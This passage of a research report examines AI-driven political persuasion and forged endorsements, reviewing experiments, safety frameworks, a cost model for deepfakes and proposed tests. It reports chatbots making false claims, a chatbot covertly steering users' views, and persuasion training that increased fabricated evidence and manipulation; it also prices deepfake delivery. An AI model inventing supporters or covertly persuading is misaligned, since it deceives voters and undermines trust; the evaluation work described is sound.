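This is still a poor test of whether endorsements persuade less than facts. Participants had only the chatbot's word that anybody agreed, and the researchers did not control which supporters it named or whether participants respected them. Facts and signs of support also overlap, since "Most doctors support this" is both a sign of support and a claim that someone can check.

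The overlap matters because the number of checkable claims is central to Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation of their results. Models tended to persuade more when their instructions led them to make more claims (correlation 0.77, interval 0.09 to 0.99). Some of those claims may have been about who supported the policy, but the count does not separate them from claims about what the policy would do.

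Lin and colleagues had two language models score every conversation for 27 persuasion strategies. One category, "positive testimonials", covered both endorsements and favourable personal experiences, and another, "social influence", covered claims that a community agreed. No category covered appeals to authority. The researchers also left out strategies that depend on who delivers the message, because the messenger was always the AI.

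Even a strong link between testimonials and persuasion in these conversations would be hard to interpret, because the chatbots chose their strategies partly in response to what each person wrote. They may have used testimonials more with people who were already easy to persuade. To measure the effect of testimonials, the researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations included them.

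One of the pro-Harris messages shows how a factual claim can work as social proof. The chatbot cited a Pew survey in which 46% of respondents thought a woman president would handle education better. The AI fact-checker gave the message 100 out of 100 for accuracy, but a reader could easily take the figure as a sign of broad support when fewer than half of respondents held that view.

### Whether the chatbots invented supporters

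Neither team appears to have counted invented endorsements separately from the chatbots' other false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50. An invented endorsement would probably have scored low, but it would have been grouped with wrong dates and false statistics in the totals.

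The fact-checker in Lin and colleagues' study rated whole messages instead of single claims, so one invented supporter in an otherwise accurate paragraph might have lowered the score only slightly.

In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. An ordinary conversation had about one inaccurate claim. If the chatbots invented a supporter in one of every twenty false claims, they would do so about once in every three such conversations.

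Training a model to persuade could make false endorsements more common even if nobody asks for them. In one method the researchers tested, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect on opinion. For two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. If false endorsements persuade people, this method will tend to select them, because the second model scores replies for persuasion and not for truth.

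The false claims do not seem to explain why the chatbots persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was 0.7 points less persuasive (p = 0.157). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of fabrication. An invented endorser may also work differently from an invented statistic, because the audience already has an opinion of the endorser.

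### Opinions and signatures

Getting people to act matters more to a campaign than changing their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

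A persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral subject. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The researchers then tested whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures, as would be expected if changing opinions leads to action. They found no significant correlation, either across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (r = 0.05) or across eight persuasion strategies (r = 0.18).

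These correlations are very imprecise because they compare so few versions of the chatbot. Approximate 95% intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. The correlations also compare versions, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

The results for the fact-based strategy are more convincing. In the second experiment, it was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at collecting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others gained 23.7 points. Several of those others focused on action, such as helping people plan when and how to act.

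Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A forged endorsement could likewise send a candidate's existing supporters to the polls without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate, and a test that measured only opinions would miss this effect.

None of the eight strategies relied on an endorser, so it remains unknown whether endorsements are better at changing opinions or at prompting action. Signing a petition is also easier than voting, and participants were only one click away from the petition.

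### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in persuasion experiments usually have to discuss an assigned subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when participants can discuss whatever they like. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

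For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation, such as after a question about personal finances. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

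| Type of persuasion | Effect on opinion (95% interval) | Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert remarks | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the chatbot's lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. Although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, 40% of those in the covert group never had one in which the chatbot mentioned it. After five weeks, only a third had had such a conversation, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page.

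Missed opportunities explain only part of the gap. If the covert chatbot had no effect on the 40% who never encountered the subject, its effect on the rest was about 0.06 SD, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were brief, and the chatbot could make them at most once per session. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey.

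A smaller test within the same project suggests that subtle persuasion works better when the subject does come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Afterwards, their opinions of social media were 0.17 SD more positive than those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced view, and a difference of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

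The 0.034 SD result is not a good estimate of the effect of a forged endorsement in a social media feed, because such an endorsement does not need a relevant conversation. The result from the open conversation is not a good estimate either, because few people would look at a fake picture for several minutes. Inside a chatbot, an endorsement might suit covert persuasion better than an argument, since naming a supporter takes only a few words. The experiment did not compare endorsements with arguments.

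### Simulated voters

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some evaluators have one AI model try to persuade a second model playing a voter. The evaluator asks the simulated voter for its opinion before and after the conversation and records how often the opinion changes.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts persuasion as successful if it significantly shifts the opinion of a person or another model. The lab assessed 18 models available by July 2025 and placed most of them in a "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation. Under the lab's rules, developers should strengthen safeguards on such models and control their release. None reached the "red zone", which would require developers to stop. Newer models tended to score worse on persuasion safety than older ones.

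A model's success rate against simulated voters may overstate how often it would persuade people. Developers usually train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which may make a simulated voter easier to persuade than a person. A simulated voter also reads every word and faces no consequences for changing its stated opinion.

Endorsements make it harder to use AI models in place of human subjects. A model playing a Taylor Swift fan has learned from text how fans talk, but it lacks a fan's years of attachment to her. It might follow a fake endorsement from Swift too readily because that fits the stereotype of a fan. It might also reject a fake Swift endorsement of Trump because its training data included her real endorsement of Harris, which some human voters would not know about.

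Simulated voters could still help rank messages if the messages that move them most also move real people most. Evaluators would have to check this against human results, and do so separately for endorsements, because a model that predicts reactions to arguments well may be bad at predicting reactions to famous people.

The scoring also gives the same credit to a model that changes an opinion with a sound argument and one that does it by inventing a supporter. A forged endorsement that changed someone's opinion would raise the score, and the evaluator would have to read the conversation to find out why.

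### Whether generators will depict real people

Many forgeries depend less on how well a model argues than on whether an image, voice or video generator will imitate a real person. Testers check this by asking the generator for pictures or recordings of named people and counting how often it complies.

In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether AI tools would produce misleading political recordings and pictures. For *Attack of the Voice Clones*, the group used six voice-cloning tools to imitate eight politicians making five false statements each, and got a convincing recording in 193 of 240 attempts. For *Fake Image Factories*, it tried 40 election-related requests on each of four image generators and got misleading pictures 41% of the time. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked pictures of the presidential candidates.

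An average refusal rate understates the risk, because a forger can use whichever tool refuses least. The rules also change quickly. OpenAI's image generator refused to depict presidential candidates in 2024, but the version released in March 2025 allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app that September, living people had to give consent before they could appear. Users could still depict historical figures, so such a rule might not have stopped the video of Suharto.

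Likeness checks, which test whether an image generator will depict real people, are the tests most likely to reveal that it can forge a celebrity endorsement, provided that they include friendly scenes as well as damaging ones. A generator might block a picture of a candidate in a prison cell but produce one of a singer in a campaign shirt, because the second picture looks harmless.

A likeness check cannot detect an invented supporter, such as the speakers in Wack and Parry's experiment, because there is no real person to compare it with. It also misses false quotations in text. It tests only whether someone can make a forgery, not whether it would persuade anybody.

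### Persuasion in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they monitor and the precautions they will take if a model reaches a threshold. They revise these documents often and have disagreed about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI included persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it tested how the model's voice affected political opinions and found that AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. This is similar to measuring the forgery gap, but the speakers were not trusted figures. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, including by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

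Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold because it considered the capability too poorly understood.

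The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations.

| Document | Would it register a forged endorsement? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | No, although OpenAI's rules for users may forbid it |
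| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Probably not, unless the forgery was part of large-scale manipulation through conversations with the model |
| Anthropic's policy (October 2024) | No |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Possibly, if the developer chose to test for it |

The EU definition is the broadest, but it emphasises long conversations and personalised targeting. A developer could therefore assess manipulation with a chatbot experiment like those of Lin and colleagues, without asking the model to forge an endorsement. The code's safety rules apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, so they would usually not cover a company that offers only voice cloning or talking avatars.

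## What a fake endorsement costs per changed mind

To win votes, a campaign can pay for ordinary advertisements, a persuasive chatbot or, if it is willing to deceive, a forged endorsement. AI has made the forgery very cheap, but the forger still has to reach and convince people. No study appears to have measured what a forged endorsement costs per changed mind, so any estimate has to combine evidence from several sources.

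### The formula

$$\text{cost per changed mind}=\frac{P/N+d}{a\times b\times e}$$

*P* is the cost of making the item, *N* is the number of people it reaches, and *d* is the cost of delivering it to each of them, so the top of the fraction is the total cost per person reached. The bottom is the net share of those people who change their minds. It is the product of the share who pay attention (*a*), the share of those who take the item as genuine (*b*), and the share of those believers who move towards the candidate minus the share who move away (*e*).

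For illustration, suppose that delivery costs 2 cents a person, half of those reached pay attention, 60% of those who pay attention believe the endorsement, and 0.5% of the believers change their minds. Then 1.5 of every 1,000 people reached change their minds. The table shows the cost per changed mind.

| People who see each item | Item costs $1,000 to make | Item costs $10 to make |
|---|---|---|
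| 1,000,000 | $14.00 | $13.34 |
| 10,000 | $80.00 | $14.00 |
| 1,000 | $680.00 | $20.00 |

Delivery alone costs $13.33 per changed mind, so a forger who shows one fake to a million people saves almost nothing per changed mind by making it more cheaply. If only 1,000 people see the fake, the same cut in production cost reduces the total cost by 97%.

### Current prices

The $10 in the example is a realistic price for an AI-made item. In late 2026, Google charged developers about 10 cents per second of AI-generated video and about 3 cents for a standard picture. A 30-second video would cost about $3, or about $12 if only one attempt in four were good enough to use. The $1,000 is an assumed price for a similar forgery made without AI.

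Labour can cost more than the AI. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the fake Joe Biden recording for the New Hampshire robocall, said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database. Ramer (2024) reports in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, paid him $150 for it.

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated that a propagandist paid a person an average of 44 cents to write a short post, while a language model could produce one for about a cent. But if a person had to review each post, the model would reduce the cost by at most about 70%. Musser also notes that running fake accounts and finding an audience may cost more than writing the posts.

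Advertisers usually pay per 1,000 showings. In the last two months of the 2024 presidential race, Kamala Harris's campaign paid about $70.1 million for 2.47 billion showings on Facebook and Instagram, according to IDJC, an institute at Syracuse University, or about $28 per 1,000. Figures for a longer period in Syracuse University's *Biden, Harris and Trump Campaigns Responsible for More Than 6B Ad Impressions* (2024) imply about $27. Video ads that viewers cannot skip cost more. Compete Everywhere's *What we learned from 2024 CTV + Digital Ad Prices and Trends* (2025) lists 30-second ads of this kind on YouTube at $49 per 1,000.

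At these prices, the estimate of 2 cents a person is slightly low. At $28 per 1,000 showings, showing an item to someone once costs 2.8 cents, and showing it twice costs 5.6 cents. A forger would also have to get the fake past the platform's checks, or post it without paying and hope people share it.

### Many tailored endorsers or one famous fake

Suppose a forger can either show one famous endorser to a million people or make 1,000 versions, each with an endorser chosen to appeal to a different group of 1,000 people. If each version costs $1,000 to make, the tailored versions together have to change about 49 times as many minds as the single one to be worth the money. If each costs $10, they only have to change 1.5 times as many. Cheap AI therefore helps someone who wants to invent 1,000 trusted neighbours much more than someone who wants one fake of Taylor Swift.

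Tailoring might plausibly achieve a gain of that size. Scientific American describes three studies, with more than 3.5 million people in total, in which advertisements matched to people's psychological profiles led to 50% more online purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. With a 50% gain, the tailored fakes in the example would cost the same per changed mind as the single famous one.

However, part of that 50% may come from mismatched advertisements doing badly, and a vote is harder to change than a small purchase. The evidence on tailored endorsers is weaker. The South African experiment did not clearly show that a Black speaker made Black participants warmer towards Cape independence.

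Tailoring also has costs that the example leaves out. If someone earning $20 an hour spends half an hour choosing each endorser and checking the result, each item costs $20 instead of $10, and the cost per changed mind rises from $20 to about $27.

Small audiences can also be expensive to reach, especially where an election is close. EMARKETER's *$11B midterm ad race may drive record CPMs in key battlegrounds* forecast $11.07 billion of political advertising for the 2026 midterms and expected demand to raise prices in states such as Michigan and Georgia. If delivery cost 3 cents a person for the tailored versions and 2 cents for the famous one, the tailored versions would have to change 50% more minds per person reached to match the famous one's cost per changed mind.

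A single widely seen fake can still do more damage in total. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In the example, one fake shown to a million people changes 1,500 minds, while one tailored version changes one or two.

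A forger who pays for every showing must pay ten times as much to reach ten times as many people, so the cost per changed mind barely changes. Wider reach makes persuasion cheaper only when the extra showings are free or discounted.

Faking a famous person's endorsement costs much less than hiring that person. Campaigns have paid influencers from a few thousand dollars to $100,000 per post, according to the Brennan Center. If a $100,000 post reached a million followers and everyone who gave it their attention believed it was genuine, it would cost $40 per changed mind, using the other numbers from the example. The fake costs about $13 per changed mind, even though fewer people believe it. Most of the saving comes from not paying the endorser, and a forger could save that money with a conventionally edited photograph too.

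### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. In their framework, people must first receive a message and then accept it, and most experiments measure only acceptance.

In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked with a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later.

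Chen and colleagues then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. At $50 per 1,000 showings, persuading one voter would cost $100.

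Both the 1% and the $50 are cautious choices. The $50 came from campaign professionals, while the estimate from Google's data was $2.70 to $8.10. The table shows the cost per persuaded voter with other values.

| Price per 1,000 showings | 1% of the effect remains | 14% remains | 60% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.70 | $5.40 | $0.39 | $0.09 |
| $8.10 | $16.20 | $1.16 | $0.27 |
| $50.00 | $100.00 | $7.14 | $1.67 |

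The lowest costs in the table are probably underestimates, because a three-minute video may persuade people more than a typical advertisement does. The table also leaves out the cost of making the video. Still, $100 is close to a worst case for advertising.

For the chatbot, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to it:

- Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. With the cost of running the chatbot, that was $3.68 each, or $74 per persuaded voter.
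- Advertisements that offered people $1 to take part led to 102 conversations at $2.64 each, or $53 per persuaded voter.
- Recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research, cost about $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

Running the chatbot cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the money went to finding people willing to talk, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce the total. In the second group, only 73 people wrote more than one message, and counting just their conversations would raise the cost from $53 to more than $70.

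The comparison favours the chatbot because Chen and colleagues assumed that all of its survey effect would carry over to real life, but only 1% of the video's. If 14% of each effect carried over, the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter and the video about $7. That would probably overstate the chatbot's cost, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is already paying attention. But people recruited on Meta seemed less willing to engage than the survey participants, so the chatbot's true cost is probably above $48 to $74.

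Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, fewer than 1% wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

Putting the persuasion inside a chatbot that people already use doesn't fully solve this problem. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, participants in the covert persuasion group had 92,308 sessions with the chatbot. But universal basic income, the target of the persuasion, came up in an average of only 1.8 to 3.0 conversations per person, depending on which side the chatbot argued.

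Newer models are more persuasive once a conversation starts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that four models raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. If the lasting effect has grown in proportion, the cost of $48 to $74 would fall to about $31 to $47. The four models' effects ranged only from 18.8 to 22.4 points, so a campaign would probably save more by finding willing participants cheaply than by choosing the most persuasive model.

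A forged endorsement in a social media feed needs no willing participant. If it cost 2 cents to reach each person and changed one mind in every 2,400, it would match the cheapest chatbot's $48 per changed mind. It is unknown whether a typical forgery does even that well.

### Evidence from real campaigns

The Trump vaccination advertisement gives the lowest cost estimate from a field experiment. Larsen and colleagues spent $96,409 on it and estimated that this led to about 104,000 extra vaccinations, at 93 cents each. Every 1,000 showings cost $8.55, and they estimated one extra vaccination for every 116 showings.

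The lower end of the researchers' 90% confidence range is $58.80 per vaccination. At the usual 95% level, the cost has no upper limit because the trial could not rule out zero effect.

A cost of 93 cents also seems too low compared with other vaccination campaigns. Larsen and colleagues cite a Swedish trial in which cash payments cost $24 per extra vaccination, and an American one in which even $50 payments did not increase vaccination. It would be surprising if a few-second clip of Donald Trump worked so much better than cash, although his endorsement may persuade some people more than $50 would.

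The Texas calls with Governor Rick Perry's recorded endorsement cost about 5 cents each, according to J-PAL, but had no significant effect on turnout or votes. The trial was probably too imprecise to detect an effect as small as one changed vote per 280 calls, which would mean a cost of $14 per changed mind. The cost would be infinite if the calls changed no votes, so a low price per call is poor evidence that calls are a cheap way to persuade people.

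Kramer's fake Biden call had a similar price. He said he called 5,000 likely Democratic voters and that anyone could do the same for $500, according to Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024). That is 10 cents a person. The state estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls, and the high end would bring the price down to 2 cents. The cost per changed decision is unknown because there is no count of the people the call kept at home.

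The price of the call also leaves out the legal risk. Kramer's $6 million fine was 12,000 times what he said he had spent. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned others that "we will find you and you will pay". Even a 1% chance of such a fine would add $60,000 to the expected cost of a campaign. For the fake shown to a million people, that would raise the cost per changed mind from about $13 to $53. A forger the authorities cannot identify or reach would not face this cost.

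### Sharing, takedown and backlash

People who share a fake extend its reach without charging the forger. If each person reached by paid delivery leads to *s* more people seeing it, and those people respond in the same way, the cost becomes

$$\frac{P/N+d}{(1+s)\times a\times b\times e}$$

One extra viewer for each paid one would halve the cost from $13.34 to $6.67. Nine extra viewers would reduce it to $1.33.

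A trusted name can therefore reduce the cost even if it doesn't make the message more persuasive. Suppose sharing brings a message without a name one extra viewer for every two paid ones, and a celebrity's name raises that number by 72%, as it raised likes and retweets in the Indonesian trial. The cost per changed mind would fall from $8.89 to $7.17, or by about a fifth. The saving would be much greater for messages that spread mostly through sharing.

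If the forger pays nothing for delivery, making the fake becomes the main expense again. Suppose a forger posts invented endorsements from ordinary people, and 50 people see each one. With the response rates in the example, posts that cost 44 cents each to write would cost about $5.87 per changed mind, and posts that cost one cent each would cost about 13 cents. This is another case where cheap AI favours many small fakes over one fake endorsement from a famous person, although the cost of the fake accounts would add to both figures.

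Free publicity does not always help the forger. Kramer estimated that his $500 produced $5 million worth of media coverage, but most of that coverage identified the call as fake.

If a platform removes a fake quickly, the fake changes fewer minds, but the cost of each one may barely change. Removing the million-person fake after it has reached 100,000 people cuts the number of changed minds from 1,500 to 150. The forger also stops paying for delivery, so the cost per changed mind rises only from $13.34 to $13.40.

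Removal raises the cost of tailored fakes much more. If a $10 item meant for 1,000 people reaches only 100, the cost per changed mind rises from $20 to $80. But a platform may take longer to notice an invented neighbour seen by only a few hundred people than a fake of Taylor Swift.

Corrections and forgetting also raise the cost per lasting change. A fact-check that reversed 24% of the changes, as in the earlier hypothetical case, would raise it from $13.34 to $17.55. The effect of the teacher's video fell from 13 points to 5 over five weeks. If the effect of a fake fades as much, the cost per lasting change is about $35, even without a correction.

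The most serious cost is backlash from people who recognise the fake. If a share *h* of the people who notice but don't believe it turn against the candidate, the net share of everyone reached who move towards the candidate is

$$a\times[b\times e-(1-b)\times h]$$

In the example, if 0.25% of these doubters turn away, the cost per net changed mind rises from about $13 to $20. If 0.5% do, it rises to $40. At 0.75%, the losses cancel out the gains, and above that the fake endorsement loses more votes than it wins.

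Backlash may be small in a general election, since in earlier experiments, learning that a party had used AI deceptively did not substantially lower Americans' opinions of the party. But even a small backlash matters when the gain is also small. An anonymous forger who wants to hurt the candidate could also benefit from the backlash.

### The range and what drives it

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the fake that costs $10 to make, reaches a million people, and costs $13.34 per changed mind.

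| Input | Values tried | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|
| Making the item (*P*) | $10 to $1,000 | $13.34 to $14.00 |
| Delivery per person (*d*) | 0.9 to 5 cents | $6.01 to $33.34 |
| Share who pay attention (*a*) | 50% down to 12% | $13.34 to $55.58 |
| Share who believe it (*b*) | 90% down to 10% | $8.89 to $80.04 |
| Net share of believers who change (*e*) | 5% down to 0.05% | $1.33 to $133.40 |

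Some of these values have better evidence than others. The delivery costs are close to the lowest and highest prices advertisers have recently paid for a single showing. In the Trump trial, 41% of viewers in the average county watched at least 10 seconds and 12% watched the whole advertisement, so the example's 50% is somewhat high. The example's 60% for belief is close to the 58.7% in the Utah deepfake experiment, but that experiment used unknown speakers, and a surprising endorsement from a celebrity could be much less believable.

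The share of people who change their minds is by far the most uncertain input. Without experiments on forged endorsements by well-known people, the best available guide is the effect of genuine messages. The Trump trial's main estimate implies that one person in 60 responded, while the lower end of its 90% range implies about one in 3,300. The experts' answers in Chen and colleagues' survey imply a lasting effect on anywhere from one person in 33 to one in 2,000.

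Together, these figures range from about 0.03% to 3% of the people who saw a genuine message. If 60% of people believed a forgery and responded as people did to the genuine messages, each changed mind would cost about $1 to $110 at 2 cents a person. A reasonable range for a widely shown fake is therefore about $1 to $130, close to the range from varying *e* alone. Expensive delivery and widespread doubt could raise the cost to several hundred dollars, and a fake that changed no minds would have no finite cost per changed mind.

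This range is too wide to show whether a forged endorsement changes minds more cheaply than honest advertising. At $1 per changed mind, it would be cheaper than almost any other method, but at $130 it would cost more than Chen and colleagues' most pessimistic estimate for an ordinary campaign video. These are also costs per changed mind, not per vote. If only half of the people who changed their minds voted accordingly, each vote would cost twice as much.

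A fraudster can make money even at the top of the range. The call centre in Tbilisi took an average of about $5,800 from each victim. If a fake celebrity endorsement cost $130 for each person it convinced, and only one in 20 of them deposited money, finding each victim would cost $2,600. That would leave more than half of the $5,800 to pay the staff who did the rest of the persuading.

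## How to test models for this risk

A randomised trial could measure how many people a forged endorsement persuades, which is the biggest unknown in estimating its harm. Four cheaper tests could provide most of the other facts a developer or regulator needs.

| Test | Question | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does the system make a forged endorsement when someone plainly asks for one? | At every release |
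| Unprompted fabrication | Does a model invent supporters when its only task is to persuade? | At every release of a chatbot |
| Believability | Do people take the forgeries for genuine? | When a generator becomes more realistic |
| Effect | Do the forgeries change opinions and choices? | Rarely |
| Scale | How much money and human time does a usable forgery take? | Every few months, as prices change |

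The trial that measures the effect on beliefs is the most expensive, but its results should stay useful the longest, because the weight people give to a trusted endorser depends more on the people than on the model. If a new generator's forgeries are no more believable than those in the last trial, there is little reason to repeat the trial.

### Asking for a forgery

In a compliance test, testers send a system a fixed list of plain requests, such as "a picture of [a named singer] in [a candidate's] campaign shirt". They repeat each request, since the same words can produce different results, and count how often the output shows a recognisable person clearly backing a candidate. They do not try to get around refusals, because the test is meant to measure what an ordinary user would get.

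Testers should report results separately for national politicians, local officials, entertainers, doctors, dead people and organisations, because an overall rate can hide large differences between these groups and within them. In a voice-cloning test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the tool ElevenLabs blocked all recordings of five American and British politicians but made 14 convincing ones of other European politicians, according to Global News. The test used five statements per politician, so the tool complied in 14 of 15 attempts for the three other Europeans and in 35% of attempts overall.

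Small tests also give imprecise rates. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) got realistic videos of false claims from 16 of 20 requests to the video generator Sora 2. That is a rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. To estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points, testers may need about 385 requests for each type of endorser, and more if many of the requests are nearly identical.

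Some systems may refuse to forge an endorsement because they check the facts, rather than to protect the person. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked three voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined, which they attribute to its access to accurate news sources. A system like that might refuse to forge an endorsement from Taylor Swift but agree to forge one from a village mayor who gets no news coverage.

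The list of test requests should also include legitimate ones, such as a labelled advertisement with an invented actor. Otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. For invented supporters, the compliance rate is a weak measure of risk, because the same picture could be used in an ordinary advertisement. Testers can instead check whether the system labels the picture as AI-made.

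A high compliance rate shows that forging is easy, but a low one may only send the forger to another tool.

### Counting invented supporters

To find out whether a chatbot makes up endorsements without being asked to, testers can give it a fictional ballot measure and a file that lists every supporter and opponent. They tell it to persuade people to vote for the measure, then search the transcripts for supporters who are not in the file. The measure is fictional because, with a real one, the chatbot might name a real supporter whom the testers had missed.

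Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a similar test for fabricated evidence in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. A small language model played the prosecutor in historical London trials and had a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence it cited was fabricated. Before training, it made about one fabricated claim per case against a sceptical juror played by another model. After 100 steps of training that rewarded it for changing the juror's mind, it made more than six.

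The same model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so it may have missed some claims that had fooled it as a juror. Human coders should check the counts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared its AI judge with 5,401 human annotations before using it to look for eight manipulative tactics, including false promises and pressure to conform.

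The instructions also made a large difference in their results. The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of replies when they told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A test for invented supporters should likewise compare an instruction to persuade with an instruction to persuade honestly. It should use conversations with real people, because Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulation when the participants were simulated.

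If a model rarely invents endorsements, testers need many conversations to detect the problem. Even if they find no invented endorsements in 600 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200.

Testers can then ask the model whether each invented supporter appears in the file. Wei and colleagues found that the model could recognise some fabrications as unsupported but failed to notice others. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make their persuasion more honest, so a developer cannot assume that better fact-checking will solve the problem.

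Counting a model's false claims about support shows how often it makes them, but not whether they persuade people. In the Google DeepMind experiments, more frequent manipulation did not consistently mean more persuasion.

### Whether people believe the forgeries

A believability test needs genuine endorsements as well as forged ones. Suppose participants judge 60% of the forgeries to be real. If they also judge 60% of the genuine endorsements to be real, they cannot tell the two apart. If they judge 95% of the genuine endorsements to be real, they are detecting many of the forgeries.

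Testers should ask participants whether AI made the recording and, separately, whether the person in it really backs the candidate. The answers can differ, as when AI dubs a politician's real endorsement into another language. The answer to the second question matters more for persuasion. Because both questions put people on guard, some participants should see the recording in an ordinary feed and get the questions only afterwards.

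Neither people's confidence nor an AI judge's answers can replace measuring people's accuracy. Amacher and colleagues report that, among participants in the Utah study who watched a deepfake and felt very or extremely confident in their answer, 58% were wrong and 16% were right. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found in *AI Fools Itself* that three leading chatbots failed to recognise Sora videos without a watermark in 78% to 95% of prompts.

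The test should also cover text, since text alone is often enough to invent a supporter. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews from real ones.

### The design of the trial

The trial needs well-known people who agree to take part. Each records a short endorsement of an invented candidate, and the researchers use AI to make a copy in which the same person says the same words.

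Participants first read short profiles of two invented candidates for a local office and rate each from 0 to 100. They then scroll through an imitation social media feed, where they see a randomly chosen version of one post, and rate the candidates again. The ratings in the table are invented to show how the comparisons work.

| Group | Post about the candidate | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
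| No message | None (an unrelated post instead) | 50.0 |
| Message alone | The arguments as text over neutral pictures | 51.5 |
| Genuine endorser | The real recording | 54.0 |
| Synthetic endorser | The AI copy | 53.5 |
| Unknown synthetic speaker | An AI-made stranger who says the same words | 52.0 |
| Labelled synthetic endorser | The AI copy, with a notice that the person has not endorsed the candidate | 52.0 |

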